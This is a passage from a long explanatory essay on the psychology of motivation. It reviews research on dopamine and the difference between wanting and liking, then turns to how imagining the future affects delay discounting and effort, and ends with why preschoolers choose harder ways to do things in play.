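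Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, produced a similar loss genetically. Their mice couldn't make dopamine. They were born in the expected numbers, but within a few weeks they barely moved and stopped feeding. Without treatment, such mice starve even with food within reach. A few minutes after an injection of levodopa, they moved and ate more than normal mice. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, restoring 10 per cent of the normal dopamine in the striatum is enough for them to feed normally and survive. Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without dopamine*, found that such mice still preferred sugar solution to water.

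Dopamine-deficient mice barely move, so they may have trouble eating even when they want food. Their low intake doesn't necessarily show that they like food without wanting it. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* (2017) describes mice that had gone three days without levodopa. They began about as many bouts of feeding as normal mice and spent about as long on them, but they ate less. The researchers, who had to give the mice a soft gel because they struggle with hard pellets, concluded that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat.

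Caffeine helps to separate moving from wanting because it makes these mice active without dopamine. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on one such experiment, reports that caffeinated mice explored a T-shaped maze and learned which arm held food. They showed what they had learned on a later day, when levodopa had restored their dopamine. But *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Siobhan Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) reports that caffeinated mice showed no preference for a lever that gave food over one that gave nothing, though mice on levodopa learned this as well as normal mice did. Getting the mice to move was therefore not enough to make them prefer the food lever. They may have failed to learn which lever gave food, or learned it and not cared.

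Raising dopamine avoids a problem with lowering it, which can leave animals unable to move. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with 70 per cent more dopamine than usual in the gaps between their nerve cells. When running down an alley for something sweet, they left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less often, resisted distractions better and went more directly to the goal. But they showed no more facial expressions of liking than ordinary mice when they tasted sugar.

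A different interpretation is that dopamine affects how much effort an animal will make. *Putting desire on a budget* draws on studies by the psychologist John Salamone in which changing dopamine didn't alter which food animals chose when both were easy to get. When the preferred food required work, animals with more dopamine worked harder for it. This interpretation fits the mice in the alley about as well as incentive salience does. It fits less well with an experiment that Terry Robinson and Berridge describe as "wanting what hurts". Researchers stimulated a rat's amygdala, which in turn engages the dopamine system, each time the rat met a rod that gave a mildly painful shock. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed over a barrier to get back to it. Greater willingness to make an effort doesn't explain why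 the rats sought out the rod at all.

### What a face can show

All of this depends on whether counting tongue movements measures pleasure. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026), which itself uses the test, says the rhythmic tongue movements caused by sweet tastes are typically reflexive. A reflex, like a knee jerk, could persist without any pleasure. Le Moëne and Larsson (2023), in *A New Tool for Quantifying Mouse Facial Expressions*, call interpreting such expressions a major challenge. Facial expressions are ambiguous even in children, who can be asked what they feel. *Using facial reaction analysis and machine learning to objectively assess the taste* of medicines cites earlier research in which both bitter and sour tastes produced frowns and wrinkled noses.

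Some evidence supports the test. In the salt experiment, the rats' reactions to the same liquid changed with their bodily need, so the faces reflect more than the chemical on the tongue. In *Facial EMG Correlates of Subjective Hedonic Responses During Food Consumption*, researchers recorded activity in people's frowning muscle as they ate. After allowing for the participants' other ratings, this activity was still correlated with how much people said they liked the food, but not with how much they said they wanted it. Researchers can also measure licking instead of faces. Rats lick in clusters, and according to *Wistar Kyoto Rats Display Anhedonia In Consumption but Retain Some Sensitivity*, the clusters get longer as a sugar solution gets stronger and shorter as a bitter one does.

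These findings make it reasonable to treat the faces as a sign of how good a taste is for the rat, but they don't establish that the rat feels anything. The case against pleasure as the source of motivation is therefore stronger if people report the same separation between wanting and liking.

### People who want what they don't enjoy more

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* summarises several studies in which volunteers took drugs that block dopamine or followed a diet that lowers it. The volunteers enjoyed food, cocaine or heroin as much as before but said they wanted less. Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, has similar effects. Patients who were apathetic about rewards still gave chocolate and vanilla milkshakes normal ratings.

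Treatment for Parkinson's disease can increase wanting. Patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. On drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, like KD's, up to 45 per cent of patients may have strong new urges, which can turn into compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. Some patients instead crave their levodopa and visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. Brain scans in these patients linked the dopamine released by levodopa to how compulsively they said they wanted the drug, but not to how much they liked it. Dopamine is a likely cause of such urges, given the contrast between treated and untreated patients, although the scans and ratings don't show that it caused every one.

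Addiction is the most familiar case, and the one where a felt emotion is hardest to rule out. George Koob and others think that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal. If so, they are avoiding a bad feeling, which is as emotional as seeking a good one. Terry Robinson and Berridge accept that many people do this, but doubt that it is the main cause of addiction. Cocaine is addictive although its withdrawal symptoms can be modest and brief, and people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. On their theory, repeated use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to anything associated with the drug, and this sensitivity can last for years. Even among people who try heroin, only 25 to 40 per cent become addicted.

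Craving sometimes outlasts enjoyment, but that may not be the usual pattern. Terry Robinson and Berridge see little evidence that people generally come to like their drug less. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol increasingly, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. This is weaker evidence than a drinker who hates every glass would be, since these drinkers still had pleasure to look forward to, but unchanged pleasure can't explain why their desire grew.

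In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for a very low dose of cocaine and the other for salt water. They reported feeling no effect from the cocaine, showed no change in heart function or circulation, and told the researchers both buttons gave a placebo. Many insisted they were pressing the two equally, but the records showed they were choosing cocaine. Opioid users behaved similarly with a tiny dose of morphine. The users may have felt some effect too faint to report, but if so, they couldn't use it to describe their own choices.

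*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* regards such cases as departures from the norm, in which people want things in proportion to their reward value. It holds that wanting and liking tend to stop matching when drugs or disease interfere with dopamine. That may well be true of most everyday pleasures, but it matters less to whether pleasure is *necessary* for motivation. A patient who compulsively wants more of a drug, without liking it any more than before, has a motive that pleasure doesn't explain, whatever caused it.

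### Dopamine as a signal for learning

The main rival to Berridge's view is that dopamine drives learning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace this view to the discovery that dopamine neurons behave much like the prediction error in theories of learning. At first the neurons respond to an unexpected reward. Once an animal has learned that a cue comes before the reward, they respond to the cue instead. If the reward then fails to arrive, their activity dips. On this account, a burst of dopamine raises the value of whatever preceded it, so the animal pursues it more next time.

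Learning of this kind can't easily explain why mice without dopamine start eating minutes after an injection. Nor can it easily explain a difference between rats. When a lever signals food, some rats go to the lever and gnaw it, while others go straight to the dish. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food, yet *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) reports that the dopamine response moves to the lever only in the rats that gnaw it. Blocking dopamine prevents rats from developing the gnawing habit but doesn't stop the others from going to the dish. If dopamine signalled only prediction errors, one would expect the same pattern in both groups.

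Learning theorists can account for the salt experiment if they let the value of an outcome depend on the body's needs, so that salt is a punishment to a well-supplied rat and a reward to a deficient one. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) builds need into a standard learning model this way. Dopamine neurons also respond to need. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), their activity fell below its resting level when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, and peaked when the rats tasted it after losing sodium. The salt experiment does refute the idea that a cue's value is only a stored summary of past rewards. To explain the result, a learning theory has to include present need, which Berridge says learning alone leaves out.

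Most of the argument in 2025 and 2026 is about which learning rule is correct. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) found error-like dopamine signals when rats learned that one neutral cue follows another, so prediction errors may not be only about reward. Other researchers want to replace the standard rule with ANCCR, in which learning starts from a reward and works back to its likely causes. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) supports them. In the standard model, the dip in dopamine after a missing reward should develop along with the response to the cue, or even earlier. Instead, the response to the cue appeared after about 25 trials in which the reward was missing, and the dip only after about 107. According to the paper, a modified prediction-error model might be able to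 explain this.

Defenders of prediction error also have evidence. Qian and colleagues reported that unannounced rewards weaken an animal's association between a cue and a reward more than announced rewards do, and argued that this contradicts ANCCR. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as interchangeable, which would protect the association. Both sides can accept that dopamine also makes cues attractive. Terry Robinson and Berridge claim there is a consensus that dopamine's chief role in reward is to produce wanting, not liking. But they are not neutral judges, and they themselves complain that prominent addiction researchers still write as if dopamine were pleasure.

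### A motive that is neither felt nor reasoned

When someone sincerely wants to give up a drug and doesn't expect much pleasure from it, but goes out to buy some anyway, they are acting against their own judgement, and perhaps without any feeling that explains the act. They still need intelligence to find the money, locate a seller and negotiate, often under difficult conditions and with different problems from day to day. Their reasoning helps them get the drug, but it doesn't motivate them to seek it.

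Asking whether emotion or reason moves people therefore leaves out valuation that people may not feel. Hume's calm passions were also motives with little feeling, but he thought people mistake them for reason, and people are unlikely to make that mistake about a motive that opposes their own conclusions. A Humean can accept incentive salience as a kind of desire, since it disposes an animal to act. A rationalist can accept it too, but point out that being drawn to something isn't the same as having a reason to pursue it. The rats that gnawed a lever that had never given them salt are an example, and it isn't clear that they had a goal, in the sense of an outcome they represented and were committed to.

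The salt experiment shows one way a new attraction can arise. An existing bodily need gave value to something the rats already knew about, although they had not enjoyed it before and did not work out that they should want it. A person short of salt might be drawn to a packet of crisps in much the same way. It is harder to say which need, if any, could draw someone to playing the cello like this.

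## What imagining the future does to motivation

A beginner on the cello may practise for years before she can play anything worth hearing. Hunger and thirst don't explain why she keeps going, but imagining herself playing might. Pascal Boyer proposed something like this in 2008. According to *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus* (Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie, 2015), he thought that imagining future events restrains people's tendency to take whatever is available now. If he was right, people who can't imagine their own future should care much less about it.

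Psychologists call this kind of imagining episodic future thinking. It means imagining a particular event in one's own future, such as tuning up before a friend's wedding in June. Semantic future thinking draws on general knowledge, as when someone knows that the wedding is in June and that weddings make her nervous, without picturing any of it.

### What a delay does to value

Most people would rather have £100 today than £100 next month. Delay discounting is this loss of value with time, and researchers often describe it with a simple formula:

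V = A / (1 + kD)

V is what the reward is worth to the person now, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose Tom and Leila can each have £100 in 30 days. If Tom's k is 0.01 per day, the £100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.3) to him now, or about £77. If Leila's is 0.05, it is worth 100 / (1 + 1.5) to her, or £40. If each could have £60 today instead, Tom would wait and Leila would take it. If something lowered Leila's k to 0.02, the £100 would be worth £62.50 to her now, and she would wait too.

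To estimate k, researchers look for the immediate amount that a person finds just as good as a later one. In *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus* (2024), Patt, Strang and Verfaellie asked people to choose between $100 after a delay and a smaller sum now. After each answer, they changed the smaller sum to halve the range in which the matching amount could lie. For most delays, they needed four or five questions.

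People can have a high k even when they care about the future. Leila may take the £60 today because she doubts that the £100 will ever arrive, or because she has a good use for the money now. Testing Boyer's idea therefore means checking whether k changes when people imagine the future but the offer stays the same.

### Reminders of one's own plans

In a 2010 study, Jan Peters and Christian Büchel had people choose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. In some of the choices, a few words next to the later reward reminded the person of something they had planned for about the same date. People discounted the later rewards less when they saw these reminders. The change was related to how vividly they imagined the events, and to how closely activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was coupled with activity in the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events.

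Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters (2017), in *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents*, found a similar effect in 44 people aged 13 to 16. The average change was modest, at 0.44 of the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the teenagers would have become more patient, and the rest would have stayed the same or become less patient.

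The size of the effect varies between experiments. Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology*, call the effect reliable but suspect that the choice of comparison group explains some of the variation. Many researchers ask the comparison group to recall events from one to twelve days earlier. Recalling last week's dinner can lead someone to think about the next one, and then the comparison group is also imagining the future.

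Remembering the past has a much weaker effect by itself. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, ran three experiments on recalling past episodes. In one, recall reduced discounting by one common measure but not by another, and in the last it made no difference. A vivid episode is therefore not enough to make people patient, and it seems to matter that the episode is in the future. Mok (2017) found that personal cues changed how young adults discounted delayed rewards but not uncertain ones. If the cues had just put people in a good mood or made money seem more attractive, we would expect them to affect both.

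Thinking about any part of one's future may make the rest of it count for more. In *Mix and Match*, O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) found in 160 adults that imagined events reduced discounting whether or not they fell on the date of the reward. If Leila imagines a party in six months and then becomes more willing to wait 30 days for £100, she can't be sampling the pleasure of spending that money at the party. Kinley (2024) also argues, from several experiments, that the obvious explanation, that imagining the future gives people a foretaste of the reward, may not be the best one.

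People who are better at imagining the future tend to discount delayed rewards less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Episodic future thinking predicts differences in delay discounting*, found this among 106 students. But patience might lead people to think about the future more often and so get better at imagining it. Testing whether people need to imagine the future in order to care about it requires studying people who can't imagine it.

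### A man with no picture of tomorrow

K.C. injured his head in a motorcycle accident in 1981 and lost almost all of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, his general intelligence, language and working memory remained intact. He still knew most of the facts he had learned before the accident, including facts about himself, but he couldn't recall any specific event from his past. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022) reports that he described a mental "blankness" when he tried to imagine what he might be doing in the future.

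In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) found that K.C., whose amnesia left him unable to imagine his own future, still valued later rewards. Those rewards lost value for him systematically, at a rate within the range of healthy people. If imagination made distant rewards attractive, he should have taken the immediate money almost every time. According to York University's news service, YFile, senior researcher Shayna Rosenbaum and her colleagues noticed that people with this kind of amnesia do much better at decisions about the future when they don't have to construct a narrative.

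Other people with amnesia have shown the same pattern as K.C. In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2015) found no detectable difference between the ordinary choices of six people with amnesia and those of 20 healthy people. The review *Subjective Time in Dementia* notes that patients with Alzheimer's disease discount more steeply as their memory and future thinking get worse. But Alzheimer's disease damages much more of the brain than the hippocampus, so other losses could explain their impatience.

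Money may be unusually easy to value without imagining the future. *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes* opens with a choice between a can of beer today and a bottle of champagne in a week, and suggests that experiments with money may miss something essential about everyday choices. K.C. had known what $100 could buy since long before his accident, so he didn't need to imagine a shopping trip to know that $100 was better than $50.

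Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023), in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, used a task in which old knowledge is less useful. Seven patients with hippocampal damage and 16 healthy people chose between seeing a photograph immediately with thick black lines across it and waiting up to 25 seconds to see all of it. They didn't know what the photograph would show. The computer added waiting time elsewhere so that nobody could finish sooner by choosing not to wait. The patients made normal choices about hypothetical money, but with the photographs they kept choosing to wait even as the delays grew longer.

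This abnormality is the opposite of what Boyer's account predicts. If the patients had lost a restraint on impulse, they should have chosen the striped photographs. Perhaps they couldn't draw on their memory of how tedious the earlier waits had been. Whatever the reason, losing the hippocampus did not make them act only for the present.

### Dread without a picture

K.C. might have valued later money by arithmetic alone, with no emotion about the future. The 2024 experiment by Patt and colleagues bears on this possibility because it involved losses. People usually want to postpone a loss, but not as strongly as they want to hurry a gain. For example, someone might accept $70 now in place of $100 in a year, yet be willing to pay $90 now to avoid paying $100 in a year. The leading explanation is dread. Waiting for something bad, such as a trip to the dentist, is itself unpleasant, which gives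 people a reason to get it over with. The experimenters even let people choose to lose up to $150 at once instead of $100 later.

Daniel Schacter and Adam Bulley had proposed that people need episodic future thinking to take this dread into account. But six patients with amnesia showed about the same difference between gains and losses as 14 healthy people. The patients were also more averse to losses in general, though this didn't explain the result. Patt and colleagues suggest that the patients drew on general knowledge about themselves. For example, a man may know that he hates waiting to pay a bill without being able to picture the wait.

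With so few patients, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between the groups, of at least 1.26 standard deviations. Dread might have influenced the patients' choices somewhat less than other people's without the experimenters detecting it. The experimenters also inferred the influence of dread from people's choices instead of measuring dread itself. Still, the result makes it unlikely that people need to picture a future loss for its unpleasantness to affect what they choose.

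### Whether prompting helps people who can't imagine

Healthy people become more patient when prompted to imagine the future. It is less clear whether the same prompts work on people with amnesia, because two research groups got opposite results in 2015.

Kwan and colleagues used diaries and calendars when asking people to imagine events they had planned, such as a granddaughter's birthday party in a month. Most of the patients became more willing to wait, as the healthy people did, although many of the patients did badly on a separate test of imagining the future. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie asked people to imagine invented events instead, such as spending $54 at a bar in a month. This made the healthy people more willing to wait, but not the patients.

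In their letter about the conflict between the two studies, Palombo and colleagues describe the patients as broadly similar in background, test scores and brain damage, so they look to the prompts for an explanation. A man with amnesia may know that he has a granddaughter, that she will be a year older next month and that he loves her. He can give weight to next month from these facts alone. He has far fewer facts to draw on when the prompt is an evening at a bar that nobody has planned.

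This explanation is plausible but untested. Palombo's group asked people to describe what they imagined. The patients mostly described specific events, but in very little detail. Healthy people who described more sights and sounds became more willing to wait. Kwan's group didn't collect such descriptions. If the explanation is right, Kwan's patients would have talked about granddaughters in general terms rather than about details such as candles and wrapping paper.

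*Subjective Time in Dementia* mentions further evidence that imagination matters. Older adults, and people who have noticed their own memory declining, have some trouble imagining the future, and the prompts affect them less. So vivid imagining probably contributes something, but a known fact about one's life can sometimes have the same effect. Studying people with aphantasia, who can't call up mental images at will, could help separate the two, because they can still remember and plan and don't have the severe amnesia that complicates these studies.

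### Fantasies that drain energy

In a discounting experiment, people only have to choose the later reward and wait for it. Most goals also take work, and imagining success at them can backfire. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) reports four experiments on students who imagined a future in which everything goes well.

In the first study, 164 women imagined themselves in a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined everyone admiring them, while the others questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. The researchers used systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people prepare for effort, as a measure of energy. Blood pressure fell by about 1.7 points after the admiring fantasies and hardly changed after the doubtful ones. The difference is small, and wearing a pair of shoes is a minor goal.

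Another group expected to write an essay for a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning said they felt less excited, enthusiastic and active than those who imagined doing badly (2.2 against 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5). To check that negative thoughts weren't simply energizing people, Kappes and Oettingen then asked some students to imagine an ideal coming week and others to imagine the week however they liked. The students who imagined an ideal week again felt less energetic, and a week later they reported having coped less well.

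That last result is weaker than it looks. Kappes and Oettingen measured coping with seven questions, including one about how the week compared with what the student had imagined and one about how disappointed the student was. Anyone who had imagined a perfect week is likely to give worse answers to both, even after getting just as much done. Nine of the 49 students also failed to come back, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

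The most informative experiment varied people's need for water. Eighty students ate dry, salty crackers, and half of them were then allowed to drink. All of them read a description of a delightful moment and imagined themselves in it, either getting an A in an exam or drinking a big glass of iced water.

| | Imagined an A | Imagined iced water |
|---|---|---|
| Had drunk their fill | −7.1 | −1.6 |
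| Still thirsty | 0.0 | −4.5 |

The numbers are average changes in systolic blood pressure. Among the students who were no longer thirsty, imagining an A lowered it far more than imagining water. The thirsty students showed the opposite pattern, though for them the difference between the two fantasies was not statistically significant. Kappes and Oettingen conclude that a fantasy drains energy when it seems to satisfy a current need. People enjoy the success in advance and relax as if they had already achieved it.

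None of the four experiments recorded how hard anyone worked, so a fall in blood pressure doesn't show that anyone gave up. Earlier studies by Oettingen and others come closer to measuring effort, but they only show correlations. Students who had more positive fantasies about someone they liked were less likely to be in a relationship with that person five months later, and job-seekers with more positive fantasies sent fewer applications. Imagining success seems to do no harm when the task is easy. In one older study, people who had imagined themselves accepting a free trial of cable television were more likely to accept it.

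This makes the two lines of research easier to reconcile. Leila needs no energy to wait 30 days for £100, so it is enough if the thought of next month makes the money more attractive to her. A job-seeker who imagines a corner office may want the job as much as before, or more, and still not write the letter. The studies also had people imagine different things. Peters and Büchel reminded people of events that were really going to happen, whereas the students in the fantasy experiments were told to leave out everything that could go wrong.

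### Mental contrasting

Oettingen's remedy is to keep the fantasy but follow it with the obstacle. In this technique, called mental contrasting, the cellist would do the following:

1. She imagines the future she wants, for instance playing quartets with friends on Sundays.
2. She then thinks about what stands in the way now, such as coming home too tired to practise.

The technique is also supposed to make her commitment depend on how likely she thinks she is to succeed. Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues (2005), in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, report that contrasting ties people's commitment closely to their expectations of success, including when they contrast a future they fear with a good present. If the cellist thinks she has a good chance of finding an hour a day, she should become more committed, and if she thinks it hopeless,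 she should become less so and perhaps take up something else.

Oettingen, Mayer and Sevincer (2009) concluded that when people expect to do well, mental contrasting gives them the energy they need to commit themselves. One of their tasks was a stressful talk in front of a camera. Sevincer and Oettingen (2014) hold that fantasies dampen the body's preparation for effort, but that people can still use them to regulate what they do. Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019) note in *From Feeling Good to Doing Good*, though, that indulging in fantasies makes people feel happy and accomplished. Oettingen co-wrote all three works, so independent confirmation would be especially valuable.

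If the findings hold up, the cellist's estimate of her chances helps determine whether a daydream becomes a goal at all, much as estimates of success help determine which need is pursued in PSI theory. But the estimate affects a wish she already has.

### Creating a desire, revealing it or making it easier to feel

Imagining the future might motivate someone by creating a new desire. The amnesia studies show that people don't need to picture a later reward to want it, because K.C. wanted future payments even though he couldn't picture receiving them. But the studies don't show that imagination never creates desires, since K.C. had wanted money for years before his accident and none of the experimenters asked their patients to want anything new. Both Humeans and rationalists such as Nagel can accept the result. A Humean can say that a calm desire for money survived the accident, and a rationalist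 can say that K.C.'s belief about the later payment was enough to give it weight.

Imagining might instead reveal a desire. A man who notices that he keeps daydreaming about the sea may realise that he wants a holiday. There is reasonable evidence that needs come first in cases like this. Hungry people make up more stories about food, and Oettingen and Reininger (2016) link people's needs, whether induced by researchers or already present, to when and why they imagine ideal futures. K.C. could no longer discover what he wanted in this way, but he could still make choices, so desires can evidently guide people who never daydream about them.

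Hume suggested that a vivid image makes an existing desire easier to feel, and so stronger. This fits most of the results from healthy people, especially the finding that those who imagined more sights and sounds became more patient. It also fits Palombo's patients, whose thin descriptions left their choices unchanged. It doesn't fit Kwan's patients so well, unless they could imagine more than the tests suggested. It also doesn't explain why imagining a party in six months should make anyone more willing to wait until next month for £100. Some of the benefit probably comes from simply thinking about the future, whether or not people picture it.

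On this evidence, imagination mostly strengthens desires that people already have, though the thirsty students suggest that it can also weaken them. People may need imagination more for coming up with goals in the first place. In every one of the discounting experiments, the researchers supplied the options. K.C. could prefer $100 later to a smaller sum now when someone offered him both, but he could not think of anything he might be doing in the future. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as a thrill-seeker who became rather tranquil after the accident and seldom started a conversation. His brain damage was too widespread to attribute these changes to lost imagination alone. Still, a man who can't imagine anything he might do next year is unlikely to come up with the idea of learning the cello, even if he could wait patiently for the money to buy one.

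## Preschoolers who choose the harder way in play

Children at play invent their own goals, such as crossing the dining room without touching the floor. Most of these goals are useless, and many make an easy thing harder. Yet children understand efficiency early. Babies of six months already expect a person to take the most efficient route to what they want. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether preschoolers who could do something the easy way would choose a harder way because they were playing.

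Twenty-four children aged three to six watched three stories on a laptop in Experiment 1. The experimenter said that one character in each story would do what they were supposed to do and the other would play, and the children had to say who was playing. In one story, both characters needed sticks for a campfire. One picked sticks up off the ground, while the other jumped for out-of-reach sticks in a tree. In another, one character ran straight to a box to get a key and the other hopped there in a circle. The last story showed two lift panels for a trip to the 14th floor, one with a single lit button and one with fifteen.

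Fourteen children picked the inefficient character every time, nine did so in two of the three stories, and one always picked the efficient character. But hopping in circles is more eye-catching than running to a box, and the children had to choose one of the characters. They might have made the same choices if the experimenter had asked who was being naughty. Chu and Schulz regard this result as preliminary.

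### Fetching pencils and stickers

Each of the 38 four- and five-year-olds in Experiment 2 fetched something twice, once to help and once as a game. One room had pencils in a cup on a low desk and more stuck to the wall above the children's heads, some so high that a child had to jump for them. In the other room, a box of stickers lay in the middle of a carpet, and dots joined by tape marked a spiral path to it from the door.

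In the helping version, the experimenter pretended to remember that she needed a pencil or some stickers and asked the child to try to get them. In the game version, she said she had paperwork to do and suggested that the child play a game of trying to get them.

When helping, 31 of the 38 children (82 per cent) took the easy way, but when playing, 25 (66 per cent) took a needlessly hard one. The difference was clear for the stickers, where 12 of 19 players and none of the 19 helpers took a harder way. For the pencils, the difference was not statistically significant. Thirteen of 19 players took a pencil from the wall, but so did 7 of 19 helpers, who may have found those pencils more interesting than the ones in the cup.

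Some children might have changed their behaviour only because they noticed that the experimenter's second request differed from her first. Chu and Schulz therefore also compared just the first thing each child did. The difference remained, with 14 of 19 players and 2 of 19 helpers choosing the harder way.

### Searching one drawer or twelve

The helpers may have hurried because an adult was waiting. In Experiments 3A and 3B, the children needed the object for something they could enjoy themselves. Some had to find a ball to roll down a ramp. The ball was either in a single drawer or in one of twelve drawers on the other side of the room. Others had to find a button that played music to make a puppet dance, and they could try a toy with two buttons or one with eight.

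If the ball is equally likely to be on either side of the room, it pays to open the single drawer first. Half the time, the search ends there. Otherwise, the child goes on to the twelve drawers and opens 6.5 of them on average. The expected number of drawers is:

½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + 6.5) = 4.25

For a child who starts with the twelve, it is:

½ × 6.5 + ½ × (12 + 1) = 9.75

After the practical search, the experimenter switched to the other set of materials and proposed hide-and-seek. She asked which drawers, or which toy, the child wanted to play with. Before the child started, she also asked which would be easier if they really wanted to find the ball or make music.

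| Experiment | Children | Chose the harder way for a practical purpose | Chose the harder way in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 aged four and five | 7 (18%) | 25 (66%) |
| 3A | 40 aged four and five | 9 (23%) | 24 (60%) |
| 3B | 40 aged four and five | 10 (25%) | 30 (75%) |
| 3B | 29 aged three | 17 (59%) | 22 (76%) |

The older children chose the larger search significantly more often in play than outside it, both in Experiment 3A and when Chu and Schulz repeated it as 3B. In 3A, 24 out of 40 chose the larger search in play, which is not reliably different from chance. These children no longer preferred the easy search in play, but only those in 3B clearly preferred the larger one. The difference between play and non-play was also stronger with drawers than with buttons, and with buttons it was significant only in 3B.

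About three-quarters of the older children knew which search was easier. Among those who had just chosen the larger search for their game, 15 of 24 gave the right answer in 3A and 21 of 30 in 3B. The paper reports both figures as better than chance, but at least 15 of 24 children would answer correctly by guessing about 15 per cent of the time. The evidence that children knowingly chose the harder search therefore comes mainly from 3B.

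Most three-year-olds chose the larger search for both purposes, and only 12 of 29 could say which search was easier. Chu and Schulz suggest that the children may not have compared the sizes at all, or that children this age may treat more of what they do as play.

The searches are weaker evidence than the stickers. The play search always followed another search, so the child may have wanted a change. Hide-and-seek with one drawer is also hardly a game, because if a child expects the ball to be in one of the drawers she picks and picks only one, she knows where it is before she looks.

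### What a rule does to the calculation

After choosing a harder way, most children went about it in an orderly way rather than at random. Of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral path, and the other left it for only a few steps. All 13 players who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it. Among the 22 children who chose the eight-button toy for their game and didn't find the music at once, 18 tried the buttons in order around the circle. Chu and Schulz call this behaviour conditionally efficient, meaning that a child takes on effort she could have avoided and then acts efficiently given that choice.

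In *The naïve utility calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that from a young age people assume others choose goals and actions to get the most reward relative to cost. In the simplest version, the utility of an action is its reward minus its cost. Suppose the stickers are worth 10 to a girl, Nora. Walking straight to them costs her 1, following the spiral costs 4, and following it carelessly, with detours across the carpet, costs 6. In play, she decides that getting the stickers counts only if she stays on the dots.

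| | Straight to the box | Along the spiral | Along the spiral with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without her rule | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| With her rule | 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 − 6 = −6 |

Without the rule, Nora should walk straight to the box. If she adopts it, she should follow the spiral closely, as the real children did. But the rule lowers her best result from 9 to 6, so the table doesn't explain why she would adopt it. To explain that, we have to suppose that the game itself is worth more than 3 to her.

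The game must have been worth a good deal more to some children. Six went round the spiral twice, and one went round five times, at one point picking up the stickers and putting them back before the next lap. For Nora, the effort of five laps would come to 20, twice what the stickers are worth. Either the game was worth a lot to that child or walking the spiral wasn't a burden at all. Chu and Schulz acknowledge that they can't directly observe what children find rewarding or burdensome.

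### Four explanations of play

*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that even foolish or unachievable goals contain structure that helps people think and plan. Nora's rule determines which steps she may take, what counts as a mistake and when she has finished. Molinaro and Collins similarly hold that goals change how people represent their surroundings and what they can do there, so a dot on the carpet becomes somewhere to step. Nora can now consider whether she could follow the path backwards, as one child did, and can tell whether she has succeeded. On this theory, she may find ideas that neither her knowledge nor the evidence in front of her would have suggested, and other people can adapt them without sharing her reasons. The theory predicts that children will set themselves definite rules and keep to them, whether or not the rules are useful, as most of the players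 did.

In the 1890s, Karl Groos defended the theory that play is practice for adult life. If so, children should choose ways of playing that stretch a skill they haven't mastered. Jumping for a pencil fits this well, but walking along a line of dots fits less well because four-year-olds can already do it. There is also little evidence from other species that play improves the skills it resembles. Kittens raised without toys become as successful at hunting as kittens raised with them.

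Children also play to find things out. Eleven-month-olds tend to bang a toy that seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that seemed to float. A child looking only for information should ignore the spiral, since she can see all of it from the door. The hide-and-seek results are less of a problem for this theory than they seem. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If Nora expects the ball to be in whichever drawers she picks, a single drawer gives her nothing to find out, but twelve equally likely drawers give her log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, so she should choose the twelve if she wants to learn something from the game.

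She might also follow the spiral to find out what she can do. In *What Should I Do Now?* (Colas, Chu and colleagues, 2024), Chu herself describes play as exploration in which players try to find out what problems they can pose and solve, so her theory is harder to separate from information-seeking than the contrast between them suggests. The experiments also can't show whether children prefer activities at which they are improving, because each child played only one game.

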